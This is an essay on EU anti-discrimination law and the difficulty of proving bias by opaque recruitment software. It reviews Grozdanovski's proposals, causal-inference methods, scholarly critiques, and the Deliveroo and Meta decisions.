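Other ways of helping the employer would disadvantage the applicant less. The employer could compensate her and recover the money from its supplier, if their contract allows. Xenidis raises vicarious liability as a possible source of inspiration. Under that doctrine, an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if it was not at fault. Applied to software, the doctrine would keep the employer liable without implying that anyone in the company had meant to exclude women.

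*Draehmpaehl* allows national law to cap compensation at three months' salary for an applicant who would not have got the job anyway because the successful candidate was better qualified. The Court required the employer to prove this because the employer holds all the applications. An employer with opaque software also holds them, and can ask people to reassess the candidates without knowing how the software ranked them.

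### Proving where the bias came from

Even if a court accepted the defence in principle, the employer would have to prove what caused the bias, and an opaque algorithm hides the cause from the employer too. Grozdanovski examined causal proof with Binkyte and Zhioua, two researchers from Inria, the French computer science institute. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (2022), they argued that simple comparisons between groups can exaggerate discrimination, hide it or even reverse its apparent direction.

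One reason an algorithm can appear biased is a confounder, a factor that influences both the characteristic and the outcome. In one example, a hiring system appears to prefer conservatives. Richer candidates are more likely both to be conservative and to have attended a reputable university, so conservatives would do better even if the system ignored politics.

A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from the characteristic to the outcome. In 1973, graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 34 per cent of female applicants, but the rates within each department were about the same for men and women. The mediator was the choice of department. Suppose, for example, that one department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and another admits 20 per cent, regardless of sex. If 60 out of 100 men and 35 out of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest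 apply to the second, 44 men and 34 women will get in.

Whether a mediator excuses the difference is a separate question. Binkyte and colleagues distinguish explaining variables, such as job-relevant community service, from proxy variables, such as a home address. Statistics cannot show which kind a mediator is. In court, the question is much the same as whether the employer can justify an indirectly discriminatory criterion.

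They define the average causal effect as P(selected | do(A = 1)) − P(selected | do(A = 0)). A is the protected characteristic, and "do" means setting its value instead of observing it, which removes the influence of confounders. A second measure, the natural direct effect, is the effect of changing the characteristic while leaving the mediators as they would have been without the change. For the woman in the shortlist case, this requires estimating how the software would have ranked a man with the same degree from the same women's college. No such man exists, so his ranking cannot be estimated from the data, a problem statisticians call a violation of positivity.

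These methods address whether sex affected the shortlist, but the defence also requires the employer to prove why the software came to use the criterion. The closest Binkyte and colleagues come to addressing this is a test of the company's earlier decisions. They suggest that if sex was already associated with hiring before the company used the software, the decision would have been the same without the software, and attention should turn to the company's general practice. An employer with such a record would presumably lose the defence. A record without that association would help, but it would not show that the software had developed the bias autonomously, because the bias could still have come from the producer's data.

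Any such analysis needs a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which others. Experts can disagree about the graph, different algorithms can derive different graphs from the same data, and small differences between graphs can produce very different estimates of discrimination. Since the employer would have to prove the defence, it would lose if the experts' disagreement could not be resolved.

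Reverse engineering the software may not be realistic either. The paper cites an estimate of up to 8.5 years for the program in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey criminal case about DNA-matching software. That figure is a poor guide to recruitment tools, which an employer can test much faster by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name or title. But these tests would show only that the software was biased, not where the bias came from, so they would be more useful to the applicant than to the employer.

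An employer that cannot inspect the software therefore has little chance of proving the defence. If it can, it knows the criterion and can try to justify it. It would still want the defence if it could not justify the criterion, but those are the cases in which a court should be least willing to leave the applicant without a remedy.

Grozdanovski returned to the subject in a 2022 conference paper on non-human agency and who is liable when AI is involved in harm. In 2025, however, with the AI Act in mind, he wrote that one can reasonably assume that deployers know what their system can do and what data and instructions went into it, and can therefore explain why one applicant succeeded and another did not. This undercuts the defence, because an employer in that position would not have to guess at its reasons. The assumption is probably too optimistic for now, since the Act's high-risk rules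 do not yet apply to recruitment software.

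## How the article was cited and whether its diagnosis holds

Grozdanovski's article has received modest academic attention. In December 2025, the University of Liège's repository listed ten citations, including one self-citation, from Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The total is probably higher because Scopus covers books and national law journals unevenly.

### Passing citations and engagement

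Parviainen cites the article in more than a dozen footnotes, mostly in passing. She cites it on how opacity hides discrimination (page 119), on member states' freedom to decide what shifts the burden of proof (pages 114 and 115), and on national courts' duty to follow the Court of Justice's rulings (page 117). Few EU lawyers would dispute these points, and she could have cited other sources for them.

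Her account of what the GDPR obliges employers to disclose draws on pages 121 to 124 of Grozdanovski's article, and like him she wants applicants to use those disclosures as evidence. She disagrees with him about employers, arguing that shifting the burden of proof should not overburden them, because they choose whether to use such software and which kind, and they can get information about it. Her footnote to that sentence says "Compare" and cites his page 126, which is how lawyers cite a source that takes a different view.

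Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, responds to both of his proposals. She notes that a defence based on the absence of human agency would probably raise the questions courts ask about vicarious liability, and she would rather avoid them. If an employer's paper form deducted five points from anyone who had attended a girls' school, the employer would be liable whatever the person adding up the scores was thinking, and she sees no reason to treat software differently. The equality directives support her argument because they require that there "shall be no direct or indirect discrimination" and do not mention a wrongdoer, whereas Australian law requires a "person" to have discriminated.

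She finds the joint reading useful but insufficient, because many employment decisions are not solely automated and a person's own data does not show how the employer treated others. The *SCHUFA* judgment weakened the first objection a few months later, but the second still applies.

### Does the claimant have to see inside the software?

Grozdanovski wrote in his abstract that the parties cannot begin to argue about the evidence without lifting the "veil of algorithmic opacity". His diagnosis depends more on whether this is true than on anything else in the later literature.

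Carter (2024), in *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, comes close to Grozdanovski's view. She argues that the opacity of machine learning prevents claimants from making a prima facie case of direct discrimination, because they cannot show that a protected characteristic caused the treatment. In indirect discrimination cases, however, she thinks the problems mainly arise after the burden of proof has shifted and the employer tries to justify its practice.

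In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell analysed the evidence claimants need. As Parviainen summarises them, a claimant has to show what the particular harm is, which protected group suffers it, and that the harm is disproportionate compared with others in a similar situation. This is demanding for someone who has only a rejection email, but these are facts about outcomes, so she could in principle establish them without knowing how the software works.

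Kelly-Lyth states that knowledge of an algorithm's inner workings "is not a prerequisite" for a successful case. A claimant who can show that a system puts her group at a disadvantage has a prima facie case of indirect discrimination. For direct discrimination, it should be enough to show, for instance by running a simulation, that the system would have given better treatment to a similar person without her protected characteristic. Opacity then hurts the employer, because a court could find that an employer who cannot explain the software cannot justify the disadvantage either.

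She also questions the implied comparison with human recruiters, who can invent reasons for a decision afterwards and may not know their own biases. Nobody can inspect a manager's past experience the way an expert can inspect training data. She adds that it is unclear how common true black boxes are in employment. That point is weaker now than it was in 2023. Parviainen's doctoral dissertation, *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law* (2026), describes a shift from task-specific tools to systems built on large language models, which are much harder to interpret.

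Parviainen's 2024 article reaches a similar conclusion to Kelly-Lyth's by different reasoning. Parviainen argues that a court can infer less favourable treatment from the software's results, whereas some scholars believe that proving it requires examining how the software works internally. If software ranks women's CVs below comparable CVs from men, the lower ranking is itself the less favourable treatment. The claimant still has to link it to sex, but she doesn't need the technical details. The standard of proof at this stage is also fairly low. Parviainen requires only that discrimination be probable or likely, and cites other scholars who would accept facts that call for an explanation if discrimination is a plausible one.

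She suggests situation testing with paired applications, and generative AI could write hundreds of them. She doubts this would work on software built on a large language model, since such software can produce different results for the same CV. This seems too pessimistic. Random variation makes one pair unreliable, but over several hundred pairs it should largely cancel out, while a consistent preference for men would remain. The practical obstacles are more serious. The vacancy may have closed by the time the applicant becomes suspicious, and an employer would probably notice hundreds of near-identical applications.

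### What *Danfoss* and *Schuch-Ghannadan* add

The view that a claimant does not need to see inside the software rests on case law older than the equality directives. In the training slides for lawyers *Proving discrimination*, Iordache (2025) traces the burden-shifting rule to two judgments, *Danfoss* and the 1993 equal pay case *Enderby*.

In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish union challenged the individual supplements that a company paid on top of basic wages under an obscure pay system. The union's figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85 per cent more than women on average. Such a difference shifts the burden of proof only if the claimant shows it across a relatively large number of employees.

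Kelly-Lyth cites *Danfoss* directly against Grozdanovski's argument about opacity, and the judgment answers part of that argument well. The union did not know the pay criteria and did not need to, but it did have the pay figures. The judgment therefore helps claimants who cannot see how a system works, but only if they can see its results for other people.

*Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019) partly fills this gap. A researcher at the Medical University of Vienna challenged an Austrian law that let universities keep part-time staff on fixed-term contracts for eight years, compared with six for full-time staff. She argued that this disadvantaged women, who are more likely to work part-time. The Court held that she could rely on general data about the national labour market if she had no access to statistics on the workers concerned or could obtain them only with difficulty.

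A rejected applicant could try the same argument, but she would not know which statistics to look up unless she knew what the software penalises. The researcher did not have this problem, because the Austrian rule was public and anyone could see that figures on part-time work were relevant. The joint reading could help the applicant most here. If the employer's explanation under the GDPR shows that career breaks lowered her score, she can use national data on who takes them, even though she will never see the other applications. Grozdanovski's first proposal and the case law that critics hold against him are therefore more useful together than alone.

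### The shortlist case with numbers

An invented example shows how useful the missing information would be. Suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply for a group of similar jobs, and the software shortlists 10 women and 40 men. That is 5 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men, so a man is four times as likely to be shortlisted. If the software had picked 50 applicants at random, it would have chosen 10 or fewer women about once in 300,000 tries.

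A court would have good reason to shift the burden of proof based on those figures, but as with the Berkeley admissions, the cause cannot be determined from them. If 40 of the women and 160 of the men hold a particular certificate, and the software shortlists a quarter of the holders and nobody else, the result is also 10 women and 40 men. The claim would then be for indirect discrimination, and the employer might justify the requirement if the job calls for the certificate.

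The rejected applicant has none of these numbers. She knows that she was unsuccessful, but not that 189 other women and 160 men were too. Even with the shortlist, she could not rule out that 80 women and 320 men had applied, in which case the success rate would have been 12.5 per cent for both groups.

In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out that indirect discrimination can stay hidden from the organisation too. An employer that never compares its success rates by sex might not know about the gap.

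Kelly-Lyth accepts this part of the diagnosis. She writes that proving discrimination without access to information is "nearly impossible", which is close to Grozdanovski's conclusion. But she denies that technical opacity defeats the law, and attributes the difficulty to employers and suppliers withholding information they could release. She would therefore require employers to publish assessments of their algorithms in a set format, so that a claimant or a trade union could read the outcomes without suing first.

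### How this differs from a general presumption

Both the *Danfoss* route and the general presumption that Grozdanovski rejected would make an employer with opaque software prove that it did not discriminate. But under *Danfoss* the claimant must find the outcome figures, while a general presumption would require the employer, which holds the applications, to produce them.

This makes the presumption less harsh than he feared. An employer whose software shortlisted 12.5 per cent of both sexes could answer a claim of indirect discrimination with those figures, without anyone having to examine the software. A claim of direct discrimination would be harder to answer with them, because equal rates do not prove that the software treated a particular woman fairly. An employer with rates of 5 and 20 per cent and no explanation for the difference would struggle to defend itself, but under *Danfoss*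 it would already struggle if the figures were disclosed.

Parviainen proposes a middle course for software that is too complex to explain. She would shift the burden of proof to the employer if an applicant meets the advertised criteria, belongs to a protected group, was rejected, and can show that a similar test application without signs of the protected characteristic did better. The applicant would not need group statistics, but the case may rest on a single comparison. Since she describes the answers of such systems as inconsistent, some employers would have to defend themselves against a chance result. A court could reduce that risk by asking for several test applications.

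She also suggests that an employer's breach of its duties to inform applicants could be enough to shift the burden of proof, especially if the employer ignores those duties completely. This goes further than *Meister*, where the employer's silence was only one factor among several. It is still not a general presumption, because an employer can avoid it by giving the information. She accepts that her approach as a whole would in effect limit employers to software they can explain.

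### Decisions against Deliveroo and Meta

Claimants have won cases about algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithmic discrimination is impossible to prove. In an early example, Italian trade unions won a case against the food delivery company Deliveroo at the Bologna Labour Tribunal on 31 December 2020, shortly before the article appeared. The case concerned software that scored riders on their participation and reliability in Deliveroo's booking system. According to Carter, riders who were less active or had cancelled bookings ranked lower and were less likely to get work.

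The scoring rules were enough for the unions to make their case without the code. The software did not take into account why a rider had cancelled, so it treated riders who were ill or on strike like those who had not turned up. The court concluded that protected groups were likely to suffer a particular disadvantage and found indirect discrimination. Deliveroo did not show the court how the software calculated the scores in practice, so the software's opacity did not help the company's defence. The order was binding on Deliveroo but not on other courts.

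The Facebook cases are a better test because outsiders did not know the criteria. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought advertisements for real vacancies and recorded who saw them. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that men made up 91 per cent of the audience for mechanics' jobs, and women 79 per cent of the audience for pre-school jobs. These percentages cover six countries, not the Netherlands alone. The two advertisements skewed in opposite directions, so a surplus of men or women among Facebook's users cannot explain both results.

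Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took this evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They described the algorithm as a black box, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, an announcement by their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of gender.

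Meta conceded that gender data could be part of the algorithm. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, it did not refute the suggestion that this could reinforce stereotypes, and so it failed to rebut the presumption. Meta had said publicly in 2023 that advertisers could not target job advertisements by gender. This did not answer the complaint, which concerned what the algorithm did after an advertiser had placed the advertisement. The Institute's rulings are not legally binding, although some news reports described the outcome as an order to change the algorithm.

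In France, the women's organisations Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures brought a similar complaint with Global Witness, again using its research. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that on 10 October 2025 the Defender of Rights, the French equality body, also found indirect sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta take measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on them. This recommendation is not binding either. A Meta spokesperson said that the company disagreed and was "assessing our options", according to the fuller version of the story on LexisNexis.

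The French finding of indirect discrimination is also slightly odd in law. According to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the Defender of Rights wrote that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", which sounds like the definition of direct discrimination. If the algorithm uses gender as an input, as Meta admitted it could, one could argue that this was direct discrimination and that no legitimate aim could justify it. The campaigners did not need to win that argument, because the lopsided audiences were enough to establish indirect discrimination.

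"Impossible to prove" is too strong a description of algorithmic discrimination. In the Facebook cases, campaigners made a prima facie case against an opaque algorithm from the outside, much as Kelly-Lyth and Parviainen said a claimant could. But anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook and find out who saw it. An applicant screened by a recruiter's software learns only whether she got through, and she seldom has the support of an organisation that can run tests in six countries. Grozdanovski's diagnosis is still convincing for an individual applicant facing one employer's private system.

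Parviainen has become less optimistic. In her dissertation, she still thinks courts could shift the burden of proof sooner when software is opaque, but she concludes that EU law does not protect job applicants adequately. Lower standards of proof help only people who can start proceedings, and those who win may get money but not the job.

Grozdanovski's complaint on behalf of employers is harder to test against these decisions. Deliveroo scored riders in its own booking system, and Meta runs its own advertising algorithm, so neither was in the position of a company that had bought software and could not find out how it ranked people.
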